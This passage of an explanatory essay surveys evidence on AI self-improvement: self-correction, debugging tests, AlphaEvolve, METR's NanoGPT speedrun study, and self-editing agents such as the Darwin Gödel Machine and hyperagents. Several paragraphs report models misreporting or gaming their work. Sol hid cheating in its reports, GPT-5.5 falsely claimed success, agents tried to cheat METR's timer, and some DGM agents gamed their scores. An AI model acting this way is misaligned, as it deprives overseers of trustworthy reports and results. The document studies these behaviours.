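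OpenAI recommended that developers replace SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.5 solved 58.6 per cent of the benchmark's problems. SWE-Bench Pro also depends on tests that people wrote for particular repairs, so its scores could have the same faults. OpenAI now also relies on private tests such as Expert-SWE, whose tasks it estimates would take people a median of 20 hours. Models are less likely to have seen private problems in training, but outsiders can't check whether the tests are sound.

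### Whether models can correct their own mistakes

In most of these experiments, researchers give the model a bug report or a failing test that shows something is wrong. A machine that improves itself would sometimes have to detect errors without that help. To study this, researchers ask a model to check its own answer and compare the result with its performance when it gets outside feedback.

The early results were poor. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4 arithmetic word problems, then asked it to review and revise its answers. Its accuracy fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 after one review and 89 after a second, because it changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than it fixed wrong ones. When the researchers used the answer key to have it reconsider only its wrong answers, accuracy rose to 97.5 per cent. That comparison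 overstates the benefit of outside feedback, however, since the model had no chance to spoil a correct answer.

Programming gives a fairer comparison, because a human programmer can also run the tests. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023), Theo Olausson and colleagues had models explain why a program had failed its tests and then write a new version. The gains were often small, and sometimes the models would have done as well by using the same computing power to write several new programs from scratch. When human programmers explained the fault instead, GPT-4 repaired about one and a half times as many programs. Its main weakness was therefore diagnosis, the second of the five steps.

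Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) suggests that models often fail to look for mistakes they can find. Tsui planted errors in text that the models treated as their own, and also presented the same errors as a user's. On average, the fourteen models failed to correct 64.5 per cent of the errors in their own text that they could correct in a user's. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut these failures by 89.3 per cent.

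Tsui's explanation is that the human writing used to train models rarely shows someone making a mistake and then correcting it. Models trained by trial and error, with a reward for correct final answers, do learn to correct themselves. Most leading models now get a lot of this training, so the title of Huang and colleagues' paper is no longer true in general. But the reward has to come from a verifier, so models still need outside feedback during training.

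Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, trace this dependence back to EURISKO, Lenat's program that searched for its own rules of thumb. Its success relied heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand. They consider reliable internal evaluation still a challenge for today's agents.

A model may also recognise a fault in its work and leave it out of its report. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-5.6 Sol machine learning tasks with instructions to reach impossibly good scores. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, Sol often played down or omitted its cheating when it described its solution, although it had called the same strategies cheating in its private reasoning. Better error detection would not have solved this problem.

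Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 a programming task that was impossible to complete. OpenAI reports that the model falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of attempts, compared with 7 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.4. Later models seem to misreport less often. On a different set of coding tasks, which OpenAI chose because they encourage misreporting, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported nearly eight times as often as GPT-6 Sol, released in September 2026. OpenAI ran this test on its own models, and the rates don't show how often misreporting happens in ordinary use.

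### Bugs in the laboratories' own research

The bugs that matter most for recursive self-improvement are in the software that trains and tests AI, and they are often hard to see. A training program with a mistake in it may still run but produce a slightly worse network, and a researcher can't easily tell whether the code is faulty or the idea was bad.

OpenAI has a test of 41 real bugs from its own experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to solve. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5 per cent, which was not significantly better than GPT-5.4's. It was also less reliable on bugs that had taken people longer. In September, Astra scored 78.05 per cent, equivalent to 32 of the 41 bugs.

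Even if OpenAI scored the two models in the same way, the size of the improvement is uncertain. The test has only 41 bugs, so if they were a random sample of all such bugs, Astra's true success rate could be anywhere from about 63 to 88 per cent. They aren't a random sample, because the test leaves out bugs that researchers never noticed or never solved. Progress has also been uneven, since GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna, which came out after Astra, scored slightly lower than the models they replaced.

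A harder test consisted of 20 problems, each of which had delayed a major project at OpenAI by at least a day. The models had to explain the cause from old code, logs and experimental data. In the April results, the best score was 5.8 per cent, or about one problem in 20. OpenAI dropped the test in July after a review found that some of the problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions. Without knowing how many, we can't tell how much of the failure was due to the models.

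A model reaches OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in AI self-improvement if it is equivalent to a good mid-career research engineer. Astra's debugging score is still below the level that OpenAI treats as a sign that a model has reached this threshold. OpenAI hasn't published that level, so outsiders can't tell how close Astra came.

### Can a machine repair the software it runs on?

Agents can already fix many bugs in ordinary code, and Astra's 32 research bugs show that they can fix some in the software used to develop AI. This is good evidence for part of step 4 of the argument, in which the machine improves the program that does its learning. But it is evidence only about repairs, and a training program with no bugs may still use a poor method.

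In nearly all the experiments, people had also noticed the failure and prepared a way to score the answer. Six tasks in OpenAI's debugging test come closer to working without this help. The models have to rediscover misbehaviour or badly designed training tasks from real experiments without being told what to look for. These six tasks are probably the best guide to whether a machine could find its own silent faults, but OpenAI gives no separate score for them.

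Such faults matter more when a machine makes one repair after another. Suppose that 2 per cent of the patches that pass its tests contain a hidden error. A single patch is probably fine, but there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one in a hundred contains an error. If an error affects the tests themselves, the machine may start accepting patches that it would previously have rejected. The accumulating bugs that worry Yampolskiy could cause damage in this way.

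Engineers can reduce the danger by keeping the tests where the machine can't edit them, adding new ones regularly and restoring an earlier version of the software when something goes wrong. With these precautions, a machine could do most routine repairs to its own software. It would still depend on people to maintain the tests, and none of these experiments shows that it could safely do that itself.

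## Experiments on improving code and algorithms toward a fixed goal

Suppose the salary program has been fixed but still takes ten seconds to find the median of a very long list because it sorts the whole list first. A programmer writes a script that checks the answers and times each run, then asks an AI system to make the program faster. The system's first rewrite sorts only the part of the list near the middle and takes four seconds. The second takes one second but gets some medians wrong, so the script rejects it. The third builds on the four-second version and takes three seconds.

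In many experiments on self-improvement, a person fixes the goal and the verifier, and the system proposes a change, runs it, scores it, keeps the best versions and starts again from those. When the goal is speed, the system can keep making progress in small steps, because a program can nearly always become a little faster, whereas a bug is either fixed or not.

### How AlphaEvolve works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the best-known system of this kind, which they built at Google DeepMind. The user provides a complete program, marks the blocks of code that the system may change, and writes a function that scores any version of the program. The starting program can be very crude. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

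1. It picks a program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
2. A language model replies with edits, each consisting of a piece of existing code and its replacement.
3. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the new program, starting with small, cheap tests so that it doesn't waste expensive ones on hopeless candidates.
4. It stores the new program in the database with its scores.

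The database keeps a variety of programs, not just the best one found so far. If the search always started from the best one, it could get stuck at a design that every small change makes worse, even though a very different design would be better.

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve by removing parts of it one at a time. In a search for faster ways to multiply matrices (tables of numbers), it did worse when it started from the original program every time instead of building on its own improvements. It also did worse with one small language model instead of its usual mix of small and large ones. FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, had gained nothing from larger models. This difference matters for step 5 of the argument, that gains compound, because AlphaEvolve should benefit from any improvement it makes to the model it runs on.

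On more than fifty open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about 75 per cent of the time and beat it about 20 per cent of the time. It also found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. Such problems suit the loop well because a computer can check the answers exactly. Google's own models don't seem essential. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that an open-source system with a similar loop matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

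### A small gain in its own training

AlphaEvolve runs on Google's Gemini models, and one of its discoveries made Gemini faster to train. Training a neural network involves multiplying very large matrices. A low-level program called a kernel splits each multiplication into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and on details of the chip. Google's engineers had written rules for choosing the size, and AlphaEvolve searched for better rules by timing its proposals on real chips. Tile size affects the speed of the multiplication but not its result, so AlphaEvolve couldn't gain speed by sacrificing accuracy.

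The researchers collected matrix shapes from actual use, gave AlphaEvolve half of them and kept the other half for testing. The new rules made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. The kernel therefore took up only about 5 per cent of the training time, which is the most that speeding it up could have saved (Amdahl's law).

Google put the new rules into use, so this is a case of step 4, in which a machine improves the program that does its learning. But the feedback is weak. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a 1 per cent gain in training efficiency would make AI capable enough to increase research effort by about 0.6 per cent, which is too little to produce a second gain as large as the first.

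The engineering time AlphaEvolve saved may matter more. Novikov and colleagues report that it did in days what would have taken engineers several months, while Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), puts the engineers' time at weeks. Google can repeat the search whenever it has a new kernel or chip.

AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing power. Google confirmed this figure by measurement after adopting the rule. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary parts of a chip circuit as well, although other design software independently found the same saving.

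Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports more recent results. In two days, AlphaEvolve found better rules for deciding what to keep in fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. These are Google's claims about its own product, and it doesn't report how many attempts failed. If the Klarna figure is right, Klarna gained far more than Google did on Gemini, probably because experts had already done much more to optimise Gemini's training.

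Preparing a problem for AlphaEvolve can also take a lot of human work. Google DeepMind said in its announcement that the team set up most of the mathematical experiments in a matter of hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using the system, found that the experts spent many months working out what to ask for. They often realized that a constraint was missing only when they saw early results.

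### A learning rule that a machine discovered

The new tile sizes made Gemini's training faster without changing how Gemini learns. In a 2025 Nature paper, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a machine discover a learning rule for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, such as points in a video game. The rule determines how the program's weights change in response to what happened. People normally write that rule, but Oh and colleagues used a second neural network, the meta-network, to supply it.

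A population of networks learned to play 57 Atari video games using the meta-network's current rule. The researchers' system then estimated which small change to the meta-network would have helped these networks learn, made that change, and repeated this many times. The resulting rule is called Disco57.

*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (davidlxu, 2026) reports that Disco57 outperformed earlier human-designed rules on the Atari games. Those were its practice tasks, so the results on unfamiliar games are more important. New players trained with Disco57 also did well on several sets of games not used to train the meta-network, including ProcGen, whose levels a program generates at random, and the dungeon game NetHack. Google DeepMind describes the discovered rules as better than the best existing methods on some benchmarks and competitive with them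 on others. A second rule, Disco103, was discovered using a more varied set of games and performed better than Disco57.

This is good evidence that a machine can design a learning algorithm that works on new tasks. But people designed the range of rules the meta-network could express, and a rule based on a completely different idea would fall outside it. People also chose the games, whose scores provided the reward. The process also wasn't recursive. Disco57 trains game players, and the researchers used a different method to train the meta-network, so a better rule for playing NetHack did not speed up the search for the next rule.

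Language models can search more freely because they can rewrite any part of an algorithm's code. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes how Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to rewrite learning algorithms for games with hidden information, such as poker. Some of the new algorithms outperformed the best existing ones. People still had to provide the games and the scoring.

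### Anthropic's training-code test

Before releasing each new model, Anthropic tests how much it can speed up code that trains a small AI model. The code must still pass a fixed set of correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an average speedup of about 3-fold for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52-fold for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speedup.

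Favaro and Clark warn that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. A 52-fold speedup on this test doesn't mean Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast. They consider it more informative to compare models with each other and with a person, because they all start from the same code.

The comparison with people is incomplete, however, because it gives the time a person needs to reach 4-fold but not how far they would get in a month. The essay also doesn't mention how much computing power the models used. The result is strong evidence that Claude became much better at optimising this program within a year, and that it can now do more in one session than a person can in a day. It is weaker evidence about code that experts have already optimised.

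### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants may change the training method, but they must all use eight chips of the same type and reach the same accuracy at predicting text. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, a 33-fold speedup.

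In a study published in July 2026, METR estimated how much work these improvements had taken and tested whether AI agents could make further ones. Two of the most successful contestants estimated that they had spent a total of 142 hours on six records, which together improved the time by 9.8 per cent. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussion, then adjusted the estimates upward to match the contestants' figures. On the more recent records, a 1 per cent improvement took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

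METR's estimate is rough and probably too low. It doesn't include another 500 or so hours that one contestant spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas, or the work of outside researchers whose papers inspired some of the records. Most of the hours METR did count went into ideas that failed.

METR then had six models work alone, starting from record 78. Each could spend up to $10,000 on its own running costs and on experiments. METR measured success by the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Claude Opus 4.8's horizon was $3,300. With that budget it improved the time by about 1.3 per cent, as a person would be expected to. Opus was better value than a person at smaller budgets and worse value at larger ones.

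GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300. Training times vary by chance, so METR reran each claimed improvement at least forty times. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in the reruns, so their horizons were zero. The best final gains were about 1.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 1 per cent for GPT-5.5, equivalent to one or two human records.

The contest's maintainer said he would accept about 70 per cent of the ideas from these two models, but thought most of them were "fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions, mostly combinations of a few settings. It also found from its timing logs that the program was loading data inefficiently, and rewrote that part. The maintainer called this the "coolest one" of the improvements. He rejected others, such as stopping the training as soon as the model reached the required accuracy, because they would work only for this exact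 target.

Agents had also tried to cheat on earlier versions of the task. METR therefore took control of the timer and the accuracy calculation, and added a check that the network was untrained when the clock started.

Several features of the study may have made the agents look worse than they are. They could use 32 chips at once and probably wasted many experiments, which accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. METR left human contestants' computing costs out of the comparison, although these were small. Other AI systems had already contributed to the starting code, including all of record 72, so some of the improvements that agents find easily had already been made. The study didn't test the newer models Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The agents also worked alone, and a person using an agent might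 do better than either would alone.

The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human effort. If a 1 per cent improvement costs people $10,000, Opus 4.8's horizon rises to $14,400. If it costs $1,000, the horizon falls to $120. Opus found the same small improvement in either case.

### Why a 52-fold gain and a 1 per cent gain are compatible

The two tests are easier to compare if we express every speedup as a series of 1 per cent cuts in running time. Making a program four times as fast takes 138 such cuts. A skilled person can do this with Anthropic's starting code in four to eight hours, or one cut every two to three and a half minutes. The table compares this with METR's estimates for NanoGPT.

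| Code | Speedup | Human time per 1 per cent cut |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's starting code | First 4-fold | 2 to 3½ minutes |
| NanoGPT up to about record 19 | About 14-fold | About 80 minutes |
| NanoGPT after that | About 2.3-fold | About 16 hours |

Improving NanoGPT in its later stages was therefore hundreds of times harder for people than improving Anthropic's starting code. The same seems true for AI models. Mythos Preview's 52-fold speedup equals 393 successive 1 per cent cuts in running time, while Opus 4.8 made about one and a half such cuts on NanoGPT. The difference between the two models can hardly explain such a large gap.

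Early gains take little effort partly because they can build on existing research. Most of the early NanoGPT records applied or adapted techniques that researchers had published elsewhere. METR estimates that achieving the same improvement takes roughly eight times as much effort with an original idea as with a borrowed one. A language model's training data covers many published techniques, so the model has a large advantage on code that doesn't use them yet.

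METR saw an example of this when it started some runs from record 12, a version from November 2024. The agents did well, but Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it was applying "known speedrun improvements" from later records. METR discarded these results. It found no sign that any model had learned about the records after number 78.

Agents also stop finding improvements after a while. Even if $1,000 spent on an agent buys more improvement than $1,000 spent on a person, running the agent ten times won't necessarily buy ten times as much. METR compares the agent to an apple picker who can reach only the lower branches. The picking goes well for the first few minutes, but sending the same picker back doesn't bring the higher apples within reach. A better model might find more, and the newer models in METR's study did keep finding improvements for longer than the older ones.

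The work people needed for each 1 per cent improvement jumped after the early records, but then stayed at about 16 hours while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. The contestants told METR that good ideas had become scarcer but their tools and intuition had improved. In Jones's equation, a constant amount of work per 1 per cent means that *β* is close to zero, so a fixed number of researchers could keep up the same percentage growth. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, since the evidence covers only one doubling of speed and relies on rough estimates of how long people worked.

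An AI company has code at both early and late stages of optimisation. Nobody has yet optimised the programs for new chips and network designs, so agents can probably find large gains in them quickly. The main training software is more like NanoGPT in its later stages, where even a 1 per cent gain is hard to find but can still save a lot of money on a large training run.

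## Agents that rewrite their own code

In nearly all those experiments, the AI system improved some other program and stayed the same itself. AlphaEvolve made Gemini's training faster, for example, but its own search procedure did not change. A system that edits its own program runs an extra risk, because a bad edit damages the program that makes all later edits. One way to avoid this is to accept an edit only after proving mathematically that it is an improvement.

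### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) worked out how a program could rewrite any part of itself. He named the program after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can contain statements about itself.

The machine starts with two programs that share its computing time. A problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm, interacts with the outside world and collects rewards. A proof searcher looks for better software. It derives proofs from axioms that describe the hardware, the cost of each operation, whatever the designers know about the environment, and the machine's initial code. The axioms also define a utility function, usually the total expected reward over the machine's remaining lifetime.

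The searcher produces replacement programs together with proofs about them. It is looking for a proof of what Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

utility if the machine runs the replacement now > utility if it leaves its software alone

When it finds one, the machine runs the replacement, which may overwrite anything, including the proof searcher. It may also overwrite the utility function, but only if the new function is better by the old one's standard.

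A program that accepts the first improvement it finds can miss a better one. According to Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, the Gödel machine avoids this mistake because it compares switching now with keeping its current software, which would continue to search. Suppose the machine has 100 hours left and earns 10 points an hour. Its proof searcher finds a replacement that would earn 12 points an hour but has no proof searcher, so switching would earn 1,200 points. If the machine waits, it will find a program an hour later that earns 15 points an hour, for a total of 10 + 99 × 15 = 1,495. The target theorem, that switching now would earn more than continuing to search, is therefore false for the 12-point program, and the searcher cannot prove it from true axioms. If the 12-point program kept the searcher and found the 15-point program just as soon, switching would earn 1,497 points,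 and the machine would switch if it could prove this.

The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite, and in practice the search would take far too long. The searcher tries short programs that generate proofs, and gives each a share of the time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. If there are 50 possible instructions and the right program is 20 instructions long, its share is about one part in 10^34. Schmidhuber proves that the search time grows no faster with the difficulty of the problem than it would for the best such program, but that result ignores constant factors, including this factor of 10^34. The machine could speed up its own search, but it would first have to use the slow search to find the required proof.

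Another obstacle is that nobody can write axioms from which to prove what a language model will do with a tool. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that a new testing tool might help one coding agent and confuse another, depending on how each agent's language model learned to use tools.

Finally, Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore some useful rewrites. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this, because he thinks people could not do much without a proof either. But people often adopt changes without proof, and a Gödel machine would reject most improvements that a good engineer accepts. The programmer who made the salary program faster, for example, had only timed it and checked its answers.

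### The difficulty of trusting a successor

Another problem arises when the new program will itself approve later rewrites. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes agents that create agents with similar goals, which create others in turn, like identical tiles covering a floor. Under its definition of trust, the first agent can trust the rest only if it can prove that whatever they conclude will be true.

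Suppose the successor reasons from the same axioms as its parent and takes an action only after proving that the action is safe. Before creating it, the parent tries to prove that all the successor's actions will be safe. For each possible action, the parent therefore needs to prove that if the axioms prove the action is safe, then it is safe. Anyone who relies on the axioms already believes this statement, but the logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that the axioms can prove a statement of this form only if they can already prove its conclusion. The parent would have to prove in advance that every action the successor might consider, including the dangerous ones, is safe.

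A parent can approve a successor that reasons from weaker axioms, but that successor can then approve only one whose axioms are weaker still. An engineer could give the first machine ten extra axioms, each stating that the axioms below it are reliable. Each successor would have one fewer than its parent, so the tenth could not approve another.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) recount that Stuart Armstrong found a possible way around the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem in 2013. The theorem concerns proof, so the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their properties from one generation to the next. Demski and colleagues sketch some basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

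Löb's theorem rules out one kind of guarantee about a successor, but it does not prevent a machine, or a person, from building one that works well. A system that judges its successors by testing them avoids this obstacle, but it may be wrong about any of them.

### Tests instead of proofs

Schmidhuber's 1994 learning system already used measurement instead of proof, undoing any change that failed to raise its rate of reward. Ren and colleagues explain that such systems remained small because they had to search through low-level code or raw weights, where almost every change is useless. A language model can propose changes that make sense to a programmer, which leaves far fewer to test.

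An early system of this kind was the Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, by Eric Zelikman and colleagues. It starts with a short program called the improver. Given another program and a way of scoring it, the improver prompts a language model for several better versions and returns the best one. The researchers then ran the improver on its own code and scored each new version by how well it improved other programs.

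With GPT-4 as the language model, later improvers did better on held-out problems. Some used well-known search methods that the original lacked, such as developing several candidates at once. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the improvers got worse from round to round, so the same loop can make the improvers worse if the model proposing the changes isn't good enough.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) applies the idea to a complete coding agent. It alters the agent's scaffold and leaves the language model's weights alone. Each round has five steps:

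1. The DGM keeps an archive of agents. At the start, this holds a single agent, which consists of a language model, a tool for running commands, and a tool for viewing and replacing files.
2. It picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have few working children so far. Every agent has some chance.
3. The parent analyses the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes a new feature. It then receives the proposal as an ordinary programming task and edits a copy of its own code.
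4. The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it may go on to fifty more, and the most promising agents on SWE-bench attempt 200 in all.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The last step allows progress despite temporary setbacks. The best agent on SWE-bench Verified descended from two agents that had scored lower than their own parents.

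Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The DGM also ran on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. There the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on fifty practice tasks, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. Some of the gain on the practice tasks therefore probably came from choosing an agent that happened to suit them.

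Most of the useful changes would be familiar to any programmer. The original editing tool replaced whole files, but the new one could view particular lines and replace a single passage. The agent also began making several attempts at a task and having a language model choose the best.

The improved scaffold also worked with models that the DGM had not used during the search. It raised the share of SWE-bench tasks solved from 19 to 59.5 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 23 to 33 per cent with OpenAI's o3-mini. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9 per cent of the Polyglot tasks, about twice as many as the original agent. These results are good signs that the improvements were real, although some of the DGM's agents gamed their scores in a side experiment.

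Zhang and colleagues also ran two restricted versions of the DGM. In one, the original agent made all the edits, and progress soon tapered off. In the other, each new agent replaced its parent, so a bad edit made later improvements harder. Both did worse than the full version, which supports the claim that the improved agents were better at making further improvements. Their explanation is that editing an agent's code is itself programming, so an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at editing itself.

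### When the best coder has weaker descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. For each agent in a completed search, they compared the score that had guided the search with the best score among the agent's descendants. For the DGM, the correlation was only 0.29 on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 1 would be a perfect match. An agent can thus do well on the benchmark and still have disappointing descendants, perhaps because a feature that helps with current tasks makes the agent's code harder to extend.

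The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), an alternative to the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), rates an agent by the combined test results of its family, meaning the agent and its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 30 of 50 tests, and its three children pass 25, 24 and 26. Agent B passes only 22, but its children pass 30, 33 and 35. A's family has passed 105 of 200 tests and B's has passed 120, so the HGM would usually choose B as the next parent, whereas the DGM would be more likely to choose A because A's own score is higher. The HGM chooses partly at random so that families with few tests still have a chance of being selected.

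This family score had a correlation of 0.78 with later success on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. The comparison favors this score because it predicts some descendants' results from those of others. Wang and colleagues reduced this advantage by leaving out the branch that contained the best descendant.

They also prove that knowing an agent's true potential, meaning how good its best descendant is expected to be, would be enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions. The proof assumes that proofs use no resources and that only the final agent matters, so it leaves out much of what makes the Gödel machine impractical. The HGM also has only an estimate of that potential.

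The better estimate saved computing time but made little difference to the final agents. Both the HGM and the DGM started from an agent that solved 24 of the 60 tasks. The HGM reached 34 and the DGM reached 32. The HGM used less than half as much processor time as the DGM, partly because it can stop testing an agent that keeps failing.

In a longer run on all 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, the HGM raised the score of an agent based on GPT-5 mini from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues then tested the new agent on 207 problems from a related benchmark, none of which had been used in the search. It solved 83, compared with 72 for its ancestor and 82 for SWE-agent, a leading scaffold designed by people. So the HGM had turned a simple scaffold into one about as good as a leading human design, but not clearly better.

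### Hyperagents: editing the editor

The DGM has two limitations that the HGM does not address. Each parent follows fixed instructions, written by people, for analysing its logs and proposing a feature. The system also depends on being tested on programming tasks. If the benchmark tested poetry instead, an agent that wrote better poems would be no better at editing its own code.

In *Hyperagents* (revised November 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues try to remove both limitations. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. Its task agent does the work, such as judging a research paper, and its meta agent edits the program, including itself. The original meta agent is very simple. Its prompt gives the location of earlier results and an instruction to modify any part of the code. The archive and the method of choosing parents come from the DGM.

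On Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, roughly as much as the DGM had. The more important tests were outside programming. In one, the task agent read a paper submitted to a machine learning conference and predicted whether the conference had accepted it. In the other, it wrote a reward function, which is a formula for scoring a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour. A standard learning algorithm then trained the robot to maximise that score. During the search the robot had to walk forward, but in the held-out test it had to raise its body as high as possible. An obvious formula that rewards height makes the robot stand up straight, while a better one makes it jump.

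Zhang and colleagues ran each version five times, for 100 rounds a run. The table gives the median scores on the held-out tests.

| Version | Paper review | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, but the original meta agent makes every edit | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| DGM with its instructions for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
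| DGM with instructions rewritten by hand for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing solution designed by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review exaggerates the improvement. The original agent scored zero because it did not answer in the required format, so some of the gain came from learning the format. A reviewer who accepted every paper would have been right about half the time, so the rise from 0.5 to 0.710 is a fairer measure of what the agent learned about judging papers.

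The format also affects the comparison with restricted versions. A median of zero means the final agent still got no answers right in at least three of the five runs, probably because it had not learned the format either. The original meta agent therefore seems to have been very poor at editing. Replacing it with an improved one clearly helped, but the difference might have been much smaller with a less primitive starting point.

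Hyperagents had higher medians than the hand-customised DGM, a stronger competitor, on both tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant. With five runs, the test that Zhang and colleagues used can reach significance only if all five comparisons favour the same system, so it could easily miss a real difference. The result suggests that the hyperagents replaced the manual work of adapting the DGM to each new task, which would be useful even if they did no better than a person.

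#### What the meta agent learned

The edited meta agents began to keep records. One stored the scores of every generation and computed whether recent versions were improving. Another kept notes on what had gone wrong. In one run, the reviewer in generation 55 was right about 63 per cent of papers but rejected too many good ones. Later edits overcorrected, and by generation 66 the reviewer accepted 94 per cent of papers and was right about 52 per cent. The meta agent noted the likely cause, and the next edit gave the reviewer explicit grounds for rejection.

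These habits should be useful for improving almost anything. To test this, Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and gave them a new task, grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. They stopped the meta agent from changing and let it produce up to 50 new task agents. They measured how much better the best of these was than the task agent the meta agent had started with.

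| Part taken from the earlier runs | Median gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

This is the best evidence in these experiments that a system improved its ability to improve. The gain came almost entirely from the meta agent and appeared in all five runs, with the lowest at 0.55. Meta agents from the hand-customised DGM produced no gain on the new task. However, the original task agent again scored zero because of the output format, so the 0.62 includes the gain from getting the format right.

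In a longer experiment, the researchers allowed the meta agents to change again and ran the system for 200 rounds. Earlier experience helped at first, but the hyperagents that started from scratch nearly caught up. They reached a grading accuracy of 0.610, compared with 0.640 for those with experience, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a separate run, an experienced meta agent started from a good grader designed by people and raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1 to 60.1 per cent.

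#### What stayed fixed

The hyperagents could not edit the language model, the tasks, the scoring or the number of rounds. In the main experiments they also could not change the rule for choosing parents, which gives each agent a weight of

1 / (1 + e^(−10(*a* − *m*))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

Here *a* is the agent's score, *m* is the average of the three best scores in the archive, and *n* is the number of working children the agent has. If the three best scores are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40, then *m* is 0.45. An agent that scores 0.50 and has four children gets a weight of 0.12, and one that scores 0.40 and has no children gets 0.38. The rule is about three times as likely to pick the weaker but less explored agent.

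In a further experiment, the system began by choosing parents at random and could rewrite the rule for choosing them. In every run, it soon developed versions of a standard method that gives a bonus to options it has rarely tried. Its average score on paper review and robotics was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for purely random choice and 0.532 for the rule written by people. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the experiment gave no sign that the system could design a better search than people had.

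Measuring progress by round may also overstate how much the later agents improved. An edited agent can call the language model more often than its ancestor, up to a time limit, so a later round may use more computing power than an earlier one. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the versions at equal computing power.

### What changes when a system alters its weights

All these agents are limited by their language model, because a scaffold can only make better use of what the model can already do. In their paper on the DGM, Zhang and colleagues imagine an agent that rewrites its own training program to produce a better model, but they did not attempt this because of the cost. Ren and colleagues describe changes to the scaffold as faster and easier to undo than changes to the model's weights, but less lasting.

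Changes to the weights are also harder to inspect than changes to the scaffold. A programmer can read a scaffold edit line by line and remove the faulty part. Training changes a great many weights at once, so an engineer can restore a saved copy of the old weights but can't easily keep the useful part of an update and discard the rest. Training on something new can also damage older skills, because many skills depend on the same weights.

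Attempts to have a network change its own weights go back to Schmidhuber's work in the early 1990s. A recent example is SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues described in 2025. In SEAL, a language model reads a passage and writes study notes on it. A standard training procedure adjusts the model's weights using those notes, and the model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Notes that lead to better answers earn a reward, so the model learns to write notes that train it better.

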